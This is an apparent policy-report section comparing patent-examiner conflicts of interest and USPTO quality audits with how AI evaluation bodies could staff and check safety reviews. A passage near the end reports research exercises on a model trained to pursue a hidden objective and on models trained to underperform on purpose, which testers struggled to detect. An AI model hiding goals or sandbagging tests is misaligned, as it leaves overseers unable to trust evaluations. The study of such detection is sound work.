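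The 10-point difference could still have an innocent cause. The examiner may have learned to trust the firm's drafting or may get on well with its attorneys, and either would make her more likely to approve its applications and to want to work there. The firm may also have noticed that she happened to approve its applications and offered her a job.

Tabakovic and Wollmann used three further comparisons to separate favors from these explanations:

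- They left out the firm that hired the examiner and looked at its neighbors, where she might also have applied. A firm has no reason to hire someone for being kind to its competitors, yet about half of the leniency extended to firms in the same ZIP code.
- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The advantage of future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Trust in a firm's drafting should not depend on the economy.
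- They looked at where examiners had studied, because people often return to work near their old university. Examiners who later left granted more patents to law firms near theirs. Those who stayed at the patent office did not, which counts against simple loyalty to a home region.

The most likely explanation for these results together is that examiners did favors for firms, although neighboring firms may share clients or drafting styles that suit a particular examiner. The researchers also relied on the near-random assignment of applications to rule out examiners choosing easy ones from firms they liked. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024) cites work reporting that a later routing system effectively ended near-random assignment, which would make the study harder to repeat on newer data.

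The evidence that the extra patents are worse is weaker because it relies on citations. A patent with few citations may be unimportant but valid, and Cockburn and colleagues found that courts were less likely to uphold patents from examiners whose patents received many citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered using European and Japanese patent decisions instead, but too few of the inventions had conflicting decisions.

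The favoritism probably adds few patents. A large law firm files about 1 percent of all applications. If departing examiners received 1 percent of their cases from their future employers, the study would include about 700 such applications, and a grant rate 10 percentage points higher would produce about 70 extra patents over roughly 15 years. Leniency toward neighboring firms would add more, but the total would still be far smaller than the 20,000 or more patents a year that Frakes and Wasserman attribute to examiners having too little time per application.

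### The case for letting reviewers leave

The chance of a better job later may attract able people to a modestly paid one and encourage them to work hard. The patent study offers some support for this. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a future or possible employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that these examiners may make better decisions overall, though citations are, as noted earlier, an uncertain measure of quality.

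Better evidence comes from financial regulators. In *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, an earlier version of the study, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) summarize research by deHaan and colleagues on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The research found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Both results suggest that employers pay for visible competence. A company accused of fraud wants a lawyer who has won fraud cases, and a prosecutor cannot show that skill by being lenient.

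However, neither study linked a regulator's decisions about one company to a later job at that company. An official could be strict with every company except the one they hope to work for. Elisabeth Kempf found that credit analysts who moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues overall but had inflated their future employers' ratings. The arguments for and against such career moves can therefore both apply to the same person.

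The more important effect probably varies by agency, as *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concludes from the wider literature. Favors to prospective employers are also hard to police. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, while a regulator who hopes for a job only has to know whom the industry tends to hire.

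### Moves between AI developers and evaluation bodies

Several leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute came from developers. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Not everyone who comes from a developer goes back to one. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind for the institute and is now leaving to start a nonprofit research organization.

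Elizabeth Kelly moved from government to an AI company. As the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, she oversaw agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, soon after a change of president, and her profile at Concordia, a nonprofit that holds policy conferences, lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. No public evidence suggests that she favored Anthropic while in office.

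Collin Burns, the director whom the US government dismissed within days in April 2026, was a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and that an official said only that the department had changed direction. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

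If Straight Arrow News is right, the US government treated a past job at a developer as a reason to exclude someone. Under the same rule, the British institute could not have employed its chief technology officer or its chief scientist.

Reviewers who have worked for a developer or invested in one may own shares in it. Selling the shares removes that conflict of interest, but not the one that comes from hoping to work for the developer later.

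Some alleged conflicts are more distant. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that an adviser to President Biden used a little-known law to bring in staff who later supported policies that Anthropic favored. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. They worked on policy and did not test models. A former funder's investment also gives a person much less reason to be lenient than a job offer does.

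### The ARIA case

The clearest recent test of recusal comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds research and does not evaluate models. On 2 September 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, announced that he was taking a role at Anthropic. He planned to keep his post at ARIA.

Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's letter to the minister for AI. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, where the official stays in post but steps aside from certain decisions.

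Clifford resigned on 6 September. The science minister's reply, McDonald (2026), shows that officials had known of his plans since 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. After he resigned, they let him remain until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that period and had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards.

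McDonald promised to look at ways to strengthen the process but did not say when a conflict would be too big for recusal to resolve. ARIA can hardly avoid that question, because much of the research it funds involves AI, and a chair who steps aside from everything that could affect an AI company may be unable to do much of the job.

### Why recusal works badly with few employers

General rules for public officials already cover some of these situations. US law bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled, and some senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on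 lobbying. European Commission staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid them from taking those jobs.

These rules mainly cover job talks and what happens afterward. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency toward firms that never hired the examiner, so the problem can begin before there is a job offer to declare.

Each possible employer also matters more to a reviewer in AI. Twenty-two law firms in the patent study hired at least eight examiners each, and many others hired fewer, so an examiner who offended one firm could apply elsewhere. Only a handful of developers can hire an AI tester who wants to work on the most advanced models. Suppose an institute reviews five developers equally often. A biologist must step aside from a fifth of the reviews if she is applying to one developer, and from three-fifths if she is applying to three. If she steps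 aside from reviewing every developer that might hire her, she has no work left. The institute may have only one other biologist to replace her.

We can only infer that AI testers would favor possible employers, and there are reasons to expect less favoritism from them than from patent examiners. An examiner decides alone and her supervisor often just signs the decision, while AI institutes work in teams. Developers also want people who can find flaws, so a tester who breaks a model's safeguards may improve her chances of a job, much as a tough SEC prosecutor does. But publicly calling a release unsafe is more likely to annoy an employer, so that judgment needs the most protection.

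Evaluation bodies won't soon have enough reviews to test statistically whether reviewers are more lenient toward possible employers. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 63 to 73 percent would take about 340 reviews of possible employers' models and 340 of other models, and the British institute had tested just over 30 models in its first two years.

### Remedies and what they cost in recruits

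Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend restrictions on later jobs, because these could discourage good people from becoming examiners. AI institutes already struggle to match developers' pay, so a strict rule would hurt them more than it would hurt a patent office. The costs in this table are judgments, because no study has compared the remedies at an AI evaluation body.

| Remedy | Cost to recruitment | What it would miss |
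|---|---|---|
| Publish senior staff's shareholdings and job moves | Low | Leniency itself, though readers can allow for it |
| Have someone with no plans to leave approve each conclusion | Low, but it takes more staff | Choices made earlier, such as which tests to run |
| Recusal during job talks | Low | Leniency before the talks begin |
| Sale of shares in developers | Moderate, since some recruits would lose money | Hopes of a future job |
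| Paid waiting period before joining a developer | Moderate | Leniency by people willing to wait |
| Unpaid ban of a year or more | High | The same |
| No hiring from developers | Very high | Moves in the other direction |

Publishing job moves is already routine in parts of finance. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a count of 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving it. Outsiders could count these moves because of the notices, although the notices did not stop them.

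An unpaid ban would be expensive for the people an institute most needs. Suppose a tester expects to leave after three years for a $300,000 job, and a one-year ban forces her to take a $100,000 university post first. She loses $200,000, equivalent to a pay cut of about $67,000 for each year she worked at the institute.

With a paid waiting period, the government bears most of that cost. If ten testers a year left the British institute to work for developers, and it paid each of them £50,000 to stay out of the industry for six months, it would spend £500,000 a year, which is small compared with its extra £120 million. Some recruits would still object, because six months is a long time to be away from AI research, so the institute could limit the wait to staff who decide the conclusions of its reports.

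## Checking the quality of reviewers' decisions

Waiting periods and recusal are meant to prevent bad decisions. An office can also check decisions after reviewers have made them, which could catch mistakes caused by haste, ignorance, favoritism or anything else. The US patent office does a lot of this checking, but auditors have found that its results overstate the quality of its decisions.

### How an examiner earns a quality grade

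Each quarter, a supervisor checks a few of an examiner's office actions for "clear errors", meaning decisions that fall short of the patent office's standards and that nobody could have justified at the time. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the office turns the results into an error rate, using a formula that GAO found far too forgiving.

Until October 2025, supervisors had to review at least eight actions a year for each examiner, who issued about 140 on average. The office calculates an examiner's error rate by dividing the number of reviewed actions with a clear error by all the actions she issued, not just those reviewed. An examiner who issues 140 actions and has a clear error in all eight reviewed therefore has an error rate of 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7 percent, which is within the 6.49 percent limit for a "fully successful" rating.

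The formula counts the 132 unreviewed actions as correct. Even a ninth bad review would leave her error rate at 6.43 percent, so she would fail only if her supervisor reviewed ten actions and found errors in all of them. Fewer than 20 percent of examiners received ten or more reviews in any year from 2021 to 2023. Most examiners with average output therefore could not have failed on this measure, however poor their work was.

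Other practices also raise the grades:

- Supervisors do not have to select actions at random. One examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them choose which actions to submit, so they took care over those.
- Supervisors can leave an error out of the rate and coach the examiner instead. Officials who had done these reviews said they usually counted an error only if the examiner kept repeating it.
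- Five clear errors in one action count as one.

Coaching is a sensible response to a first mistake, but a supervisor could also record the error for the office's statistics without penalizing the examiner.

In fiscal year 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, "commendable" or "outstanding". The Commerce Department reserves "outstanding" for "rare, high-quality performance". The patent office had made both ratings easier to earn in fiscal year 2022 by raising the error rates it allowed for them.

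The office defended its system in comments that GAO added to the report as an appendix in September 2025. It wrote that more than 500 examiners had faced disciplinary or similar action over poor quality since fiscal year 2021, and that more than 400 of them had left as a result. Supervisors can therefore catch some of the worst work, perhaps because the office tells them to review more actions when they find an error. But these cases do not show that the ratings of the other examiners are accurate. The office accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and promised to reconsider how supervisors select actions and count errors, but GAO still listed all eight as open in early 2026.

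The USPTO now requires at least 16 in-depth reviews of each examiner's work a year. If the formula and the limit are unchanged, an average examiner with errors in all 16 would fail, with an error rate of 11.4 percent, but one with errors in nine would still pass.

### Four requirements at once

The office's figures for examination as a whole come from its quality assurance team's random re-reviews, which cover about 12,000 office actions a year, or 1 percent of the total. In fiscal year 2023 this team found that 98.2 percent of actions complied with the rules on eligible subject matter, 96.0 percent on novelty, 92.2 percent on nonobviousness and 94.4 percent on clear disclosure. How many complied with all four depends on whether the errors fell on the same actions:

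| How errors are distributed | Actions that meet all four requirements |
|---|---|
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 92.2% |
| Errors are independent | 82.1% |
| No action has more than one kind of error | 80.8% |
| Actual result, fiscal 2023 | 83.5% |

The actual result is close to what we would expect if errors on each requirement were independent, so high scores on the separate requirements are weak evidence of how many decisions are correct on all of them.

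An action counts toward the remaining 16.5 percent if it contains a single mistake about a single claim. That mistake may be a wrongful rejection, and examiners can correct many errors in a later round, so the figure is not an estimate of invalid patents.

GAO recommended a goal for the share of actions that meet all four requirements. The office replied that it already publishes this share and that an overall goal would be less informative than a separate goal for each requirement. It had used a composite quality score from 2011 to 2015, and applicants complained that they could not tell from it what was driving quality. GAO answered that it was not asking the office to bring that score back. The office can use the separate rates to see where examiners need training, and the combined rate to see how often they get the whole decision right.

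In fiscal year 2025 the patent office beat its separate targets for novelty, nonobviousness and disclosure, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. But in November 2026, GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* warned that heavier workloads and less training could reduce examination quality. The official figures will show such a decline only if the people who produce them can detect it.

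### Ten steps in a safety case

The same arithmetic applies to an AI safety case. Suppose a case depends on ten necessary steps, and a reviewer judges each one correctly 97 percent of the time. If her errors are independent, she will judge all ten correctly in about 74 percent of cases (0.97¹⁰). To raise that to 95 percent, she would need to judge each step correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

The 97 percent is made up, because nobody has measured how often AI reviewers are right. A misjudged step also does not always make the conclusion wrong.

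If the reviewer's errors are not independent, her chance of judging all ten steps correctly could be anywhere from 70 percent, if she never makes two errors in the same case, to 97 percent, if she misjudges either all ten steps or none. The same number of errors leaves more safety cases free of mistakes when several errors fall in one case. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands how attackers work might misjudge several steps in one case and none in the next.

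However, correlated errors are dangerous when one safeguard is supposed to make up for the failure of another. The chatbot described earlier has both refusals and a filter. Suppose neither works, and the reviewer has a 3 percent chance of wrongly approving each. If her errors are independent, she approves both only 0.09 percent of the time, or about once in 1,100 cases. If she always makes both errors or neither, she approves both 3 percent of the time, 33 times as often. An institute can reduce this risk by giving the two safeguards to different reviewers, preferably ones who did not learn the job from each other.

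### Who checks the checkers

The patent office's quality reviewers also make mistakes, and the office was much better at finding work wrongly marked noncompliant than work wrongly marked compliant. GAO identified 41 reviews since fiscal year 2021 whose results managers had later changed for reasons other than technical mistakes. Managers changed 39 of them from noncompliant to compliant. For 30 of the 41, the official record contained no reason for the change.

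These changes hardly affected the published rates, because the office completed about 44,000 reviews in that period. The errors that reviewers missed matter more, and nobody looked for them. Once the team had shared a review with the examiner's technology center, managers could withdraw a false alarm but generally could not add a missed error. The centers also had little reason to point out missed errors, since that would lower their own scores.

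Commerce OIG's *United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program* (2025) found the same imbalance. At least three other people checked any error that a quality reviewer reported. Reviewers reported no error about 82 percent of the time, and nobody was required to check those findings. The office had no evidence that anyone had.

One reviewer found obviousness errors in only 3 of 231 actions, although the average rate of about 11 percent would have produced 25. The difference is far too large to be chance, but reviewers work in different technologies and this one may have had an easy field. An audit could have shown whether the reviewer was too lenient. The office's rule was to audit reviewers whose rates were more than three standard deviations from the average. If the standard deviation were 4 percentage points, the lower cutoff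 would be 11 − 12, or minus 1 percent. An error rate can't be below zero, so the rule would never select a reviewer for finding too few errors.

The office often failed to act even on errors that its quality team had found. The inspector general's staff examined a sample of 65 flawed actions on continuing applications, which build on an earlier filing. Supervisors had not corrected 23 of the errors, and for 51 there was no evidence that they had coached the examiner. In ten cases the office issued the patent after its own reviewer had pointed out a missing rejection. The sample is small, and the office may handle errors in other applications better.

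The published figures also leave out double patenting, in which an owner gets a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. Counting these errors would raise the error rate on continuing applications from about 17 to 25 percent. In a separate check of approved applications with many continuations, reviewers found some kind of error in almost 39 percent.

IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025) reports that when reviewers found a missing double patenting rejection on a second look, about 60 percent of the applicants filed a terminal disclaimer, which makes the new patent expire no later than the earlier one. About 30 percent of cases led to an amendment.

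The USPTO has begun doing extra reviews in the areas of examination with the greatest statistical deviation. This should reveal unusually strict or lenient practices, but it will miss mistakes that nearly all examiners make.

AI evaluation bodies could develop the same imbalance, though this is an inference. A developer that reads a draft report has an incentive to dispute a finding of danger but not a finding of safety. If managers recheck only disputed findings, they will correct false alarms but not missed dangers. They could prevent this by also rechecking a random sample of the tests that found no danger.

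### Second opinions, appeals and later challenges

Patent decisions also face checks from people outside the examiner's chain of command. These checks differ in who chooses the cases, and so in the mistakes they can reveal:

| Check | Who chooses the cases | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-review | Chance | Wrong grants and wrong refusals |
| Parallel examination | Chance | Disagreement between examiners |
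| Appeal | Applicants whose claims an examiner rejected | Wrong refusals |
| Challenge to a granted patent | Usually a company accused of infringing it | Wrong grants |

A re-reviewer can see the examiner's decision from the start and may be inclined to accept it. In parallel examination, a second examiner examines the same application without seeing the first decision. In 2021 the inspector general recommended doing this regularly for randomly chosen applications. The office set up an internal control board in response to the inspector general's review, but GAO does not describe any regular parallel examinations. The office did run a pilot, now ended, in which quality specialists searched for prior art themselves and compared their searches with the examiner's.

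Parallel examination would take little of the office's staff time. Examining 1,000 applications at 20 hours each would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for 12 of its nearly 9,000 examiners. A sample of that size would estimate the disagreement rate to within about 3 percentage points. A third examiner could then review the disagreements, but the method would not reveal a flaw that every examiner missed.

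Applicants can appeal an examiner's rejection to the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The office's *Monthly Appeal Stats December 2025* lists 602 decided appeals. The board reversed the examiner in 159 of them, or 26 percent, and partly reversed the examiner in another 55. Applicants appeal the rejections they think they can overturn, so the reversal rate would probably be lower if every rejection were appealed. The figures also leave out patents granted in error, because applicants don't appeal those decisions.

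Competitors can challenge a granted patent before the same board, which usually costs less than going to court. According to GAO, about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims. But fewer than 1 percent of patents ever face such a challenge, and challengers choose them carefully.

A made-up example shows how misleading this selection can be. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patents are invalid. Companies challenge 3 percent of the invalid patents and 0.5 percent of the valid ones, so the board hears 30 challenges to invalid patents and 45 to valid ones. Even if it decides every case correctly, it will cancel 40 percent of the patents it hears, four times the true rate of invalidity. Selection can also hide invalid patents, because companies have little reason to pay to challenge a patent on a product that nobody sells.

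The reasons patents fail are more informative than how often they fail. The office studied board decisions from 2021 that found claims unpatentable and reported that 93 percent of the grounds relied on at least one document the examiner had not considered. It attributed many of these gaps to examiners' unfamiliarity with new technologies and their terminology. It also noted that challengers can search for much longer. Both explanations suggest that the examiners needed better searches more than better judgment about the documents they had.

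Changes in the board's policy can also alter the invalidation rate even if examination stays the same. Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025) describes lowering that rate as a general theme of the patent office's leadership since 2025. The office can refuse to hear a challenge for reasons unrelated to whether the patent is valid. WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision not to refuse a challenge, partly because the challenger had shown an apparent error by the office. The board is also not fully separate from the office's management. *Preliminary Observations on Oversight of Judicial Decision Making*, an earlier GAO report, describes how managers reviewed judges' draft decisions and how some judges were unsure who reviewed the drafts or what criteria they used.

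### Checking AI reviewers without knowing the right answer

No court or appeal board identifies an AI evaluation body's mistakes, and the body may learn little from what happens after a release. Suppose an institute wrongly passes six models, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a visible incident within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so the institute would probably have a clean record despite six serious mistakes. If it persuades a developer to hold back a model, it never learns whether the model would have caused harm.

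Two teams can test the same model separately, then compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about 4. If both teams tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

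Governments have tried versions of duplicate review, but blind duplicate reviews by two government bodies do not appear to be routine. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes announced a joint test of one of Meta's Llama models and reported that small differences in method could change the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are also second opinions, but they are not blind, because METR read the company's conclusions first.

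Another way to check reviewers' decisions is to have them examine a system in which somebody has deliberately hidden a problem, so that the right answer is known. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams investigated a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, not see its internal workings or training data, did not. In December 2025 the UK's AISI published a similar exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models.

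These exercises tested methods of investigation and did not grade an institute's regular reviews. Grading would take many planted flaws, because a reviewer who finds all 20 could still be missing up to 14 percent of such flaws, at 95 percent confidence. She may also do worse on real flaws, since some of them may be kinds that nobody thought to plant. An institute that sees about 15 models a year could not slip in a fake model without reviewers noticing, but it could plant errors in smaller pieces of work, such as a set of test results or a single argument in a safety case.

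Outsiders can check a patent examiner's decisions by reading the written rejections and search record. METR publishes its reasoning about developers' reports, and AISI publishes some of its results, but the American center has stopped publishing its research. Critics can find weak arguments in published reasoning, but they cannot easily spot a test that the reviewers never ran. Reviewers also have to withhold details that would help an attacker, though they could show the full reasoning to another government's institute.

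*Comparison with later incidents.* The EU's AI Act and California's law both require developers to report certain serious incidents, which reviewers can compare with their earlier judgments. Anthropic made such a comparison when it revised its rating of weapons risk after discovering the gap in its classifier. No evaluation body appears to have published a systematic comparison.

Serious incidents are too rare for an institute to judge reviewers by them quickly, so it could also ask reviewers to predict more common events. Before a chatbot's release, each reviewer could estimate the chance that outsiders will publish a way around its safeguards within three months. If a reviewer gives ten chatbots a 20 percent chance each, and outsiders publish bypasses for six of them in that time, she is probably too optimistic about safeguards. The institute would know this within a year or two.

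## How much review to pay for and how many reviewers it takes

Duplicate reviews, planted flaws, forecasts and extra testing all take staff time. A government can always buy more review, so it needs a way to decide when another hour costs more than it is worth. Patent scholars have argued about this for 25 years and have estimated both the cost and the value of more review in money.

### The case for quick examination

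Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that examining every application carefully would waste money because hardly any patents matter. Economists use "rational ignorance" to mean declining to buy information that costs more than it is worth. Lemley estimated that owners sue over at most 2 percent of patents and take fewer than 0.2 percent to trial, and he guessed that about 5 percent are either litigated or licensed for royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying renewal fees. Companies also collect patents to impress investors or to discourage rivals from suing them, and an invalid patent does little harm if nobody enforces it.

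Lemley then estimated that doubling examination time from 18 to 36 hours would cost an extra $1.52 billion a year. He assumed that higher fees and more attorney work would raise applicants' costs by half, and that the office would grant 10 percent fewer patents. Companies were spending about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing, so cutting that spending by 10 percent would save only $262 million.

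Lemley also tried assumptions more favorable to careful examination. Courts were invalidating 46 percent of the patents whose validity they decided. Even if examiners with 36 hours could cut litigation and licensing by the same 46 percent, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. He concluded that society should spend the money on the few patents that reach court, where lawyers and experts already work on validity for hundreds or thousands of hours.

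Lemley's data were the weak point, because he didn't know how many more applications an examiner would refuse if she had more time, or how many patents their owners license.

### What doubling the time would cost and save

Wasserman and Frakes replaced some of these guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications filed between 2001 and 2017. Applications examined at GS-14, the grade with the fewest hours, led to lawsuits 1.78 times as often as those examined at GS-7. They used differences like this to simulate doubling every examiner's hours.

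| If examination time doubled | Lemley | Wasserman and Frakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% | 44% |
| Extra cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

The researchers concluded that the patent office is "irrationally ignorant". But their savings include a doubtful $301 million from shorter exchanges between examiners and attorneys. That figure comes from a comparison that left out applications with three or more office actions, and according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*, the researchers "heavily discount" it. The remaining savings are $491 million from fewer lawsuits and $112 million from fewer challenges before the office's appeal board, which total $603 million, less than the cost.

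But the shortfall is small. The simulation implies about 80,000 fewer patents a year, so the extra time would cost roughly $8,300 for each patent avoided and save about $7,500 in legal costs. The researchers did not estimate the cost of other harms, such as higher prices for consumers and research that competitors abandon. If these average more than about $700 for each avoided patent, the extra time pays for itself. That seems likely, although the legal savings are uncertain. Fewer lawsuits could save anywhere from $332 million to $882 million before discounting, depending on how far the typical lawsuit goes before it settles.

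Much of the remaining disagreement is about attorneys' fees. Applying Wasserman and Frakes's estimated percentages to Lemley's figures for litigation and licensing gives savings of about $1.1 billion. That is well above the $660 million cost of the examiners but below Lemley's cost estimate of $1.52 billion, which includes what applicants would pay their attorneys. Wasserman and Frakes found little evidence that attorneys would charge more for each round.

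Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, doubted that examiners can find the best prior art however long they search, and objected that the office already struggles to hire and keep good people. The staffing objection is serious because doubling examination time would take about 7.7 million more hours a year. At the current number of examining hours per examiner, that means nearly 4,800 extra examiners, more than half the existing workforce. IPWatchdog also complained that the researchers mention the benefits of patents only in footnotes. The calculation does leave out the loss when a more thorough examiner wrongly refuses a good invention.

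Other researchers have mostly favored more examination. King, in *Patent Examination Procedures and Patent Quality*, had earlier found that patents were less often involved in legal complaints where examiners spent more hours and took more actions, and thought the savings might exceed the cost. A favorable review in Jotwell, an online legal scholarship journal, noted that Lemley had "only rough guesses" for some of the numbers.

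An office could also use its extra hours selectively. Wasserman and Frakes suggested giving more time to senior examiners, who have the least, instead of doubling everyone's hours. Meurer (2019), commenting on their article, listed other options, including "gold plated" patents, where an applicant pays for a stricter examination and gets a stronger patent in return. This would direct careful review to the inventions that owners expect to matter, without the office having to guess which those are.

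### Why the argument changes for AI

Lemley imagined giving every patent application the equivalent of a full trial, with about 1,000 hours of examination. That would cost about $24 billion for the 275,000 applications a year he considered, at today's cost of an examiner's time. Spending 1,000 hours on each of the 15 or so models that the British AI institute tests in a year would cost $3 million at $200 an hour.

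An AI evaluation body also can't assume that most of its cases are unimportant, because developers often release a leading model to millions of people. Rational ignorance depends on someone correcting the important mistakes later, which may be impossible after a cyberattack or once a model's weights are public.

The argument still applies to some AI reviews. Developers issue many small updates, and most of them probably need only a short check. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can also repair some flaws after release, before they do much damage. An institute should therefore save its full reviews for models with new abilities and for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

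### How long a review should last

The earlier search calculation can show when to stop, if we add the cost of reviewing and the harm from a missed flaw. Let c be the cost of an hour of review, s the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and H the harm in dollars if reviewers miss it. As before, the chance that they still miss an existing flaw after t hours is exp(−kt), where k is larger for flaws that are easier to find. The expected total cost is

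C(t) = ct + sH exp(−kt).

Another hour costs c and reduces the expected harm by sHk exp(−kt). This benefit shrinks as the review goes on, and reviewers should stop when it equals the cost of the hour:

c = sHk exp(−kt)

exp(kt) = sHk/c

t = ln(sHk/c)/k

If sHk is less than c, even the first hour of review costs more than it saves, so it is best not to review. Lemley argues, in effect, that H is so small for most patents that the best review is very short.

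To apply this to an AI model, suppose an hour of review costs $200, the chance of a serious flaw is 5 percent, and missing it would cause $1 billion of harm. Many people share the work, so an hour of one tester's time finds much less than an hour of a patent search. Let k be 0.001, so that each hour has about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Then sHk/c is 250, and the best review takes ln(250)/0.001, or about 5,500 hours.

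| Assumptions | Best length of review | Cost | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5,500 hours | $1.1 million | 0.4% |
| Harm is $10 billion | 7,800 hours | $1.6 million | 0.04% |
| Flaw is ten times harder to find | 32,200 hours | $6.4 million | 4% |

Although all of these inputs are made up, the formula shows which matter most. People will never agree on the harm from an AI disaster, but a rough estimate is enough because t depends on the logarithm of H. Even if the harm were $1 trillion, the best review would take only about 12,400 hours. The difficulty of finding flaws has a much larger effect, so an institute would learn more by measuring how quickly its testers find flaws than by refining its estimates of harm.

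The three-week review by 30 people described earlier takes 3,600 hours. Under the original assumptions, it would leave a 2.7 percent chance of missing the flaw, and expected harm and staff costs would total about $2.1 million. A 5,500-hour review would reduce that total to $1.3 million.

The formula assumes that testers will eventually find every flaw if they keep looking. But they will never find a flaw if the safety case contains no evidence of it and their access doesn't let them find it themselves. If this is true of 20 percent of serious flaws, the expected harm from them is 0.2 × 5% × $1 billion, or $10 million, however long the review lasts. Better access that halved that share would be worth $5 million per model, more than four times the cost of the whole review. An institute in this position should therefore seek better access before seeking more hours.

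Test results also depend on the resources the model has during the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, because success proves it has an ability but failure doesn't prove it lacks one. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An institute with enough testers but too little computing power could therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

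### From hours to staff

To get from the length of a review to the number of reviewers, the calculation below assumes 15 full reviews a year and a second team that independently repeats a fifth of the work. It also assumes that each tester works 1,600 hours a year and spends half of them on research, training and building new tests. This share is high because tests take a long time to build. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that building its first sets of tests had taken thousands of hours, and it has to keep renewing them as models improve.

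| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 15 × 5,500 hours | 82,500 hours |
| Including the second team's work | 82,500 × 1.2 | 99,000 hours |
| Testers needed on average | 99,000 ÷ 800 | 124 |
| Testers needed if three models arrive in the same three weeks | 3 × 6,600 ÷ 120 | 165 |

An institute with 124 testers could handle two models at once, but not three, if everyone put their research aside for three weeks. These figures exclude managers, security staff and the engineers who run the computers.

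Specialization raises the number of reviewers needed because specialists can't do one another's work. If biology takes up a tenth of each review, reviewing one model takes 660 hours of biologists' time. Two biologists can provide only 240 hours in three weeks, so the institute would need six biologists to review one model in that time and 17 to review three models at once. Thirteen would be enough if the work arrived evenly through the year.

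At $200 an hour, 165 testers would cost about $53 million a year, which is within the British institute's budget. The American center's $10 million would pay for about 31, who could review fewer than four models a year at this standard. But the result depends heavily on the guess about how hard flaws are to find. If they were ten times harder to find, the average number of testers needed would rise from 124 to more than 700.

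Published estimates are scarce. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and suggested that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. This roughly matches the calculation here, but it is weak support because their estimate relies on comparisons with other industries and the calculation uses invented inputs.

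Nuclear regulators spend far longer on each design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about three and a half years, from 2017 to 2020, to review a small reactor designed by NuScale. A reactor design may stay in use for decades, but a developer would probably replace an AI model several times during a review that long. The idea of approving a design before anyone builds it is still useful. An AI institute could similarly assess a developer's safeguards and monitoring between launches, and keep the weeks before a launch for tests that need the finished model.

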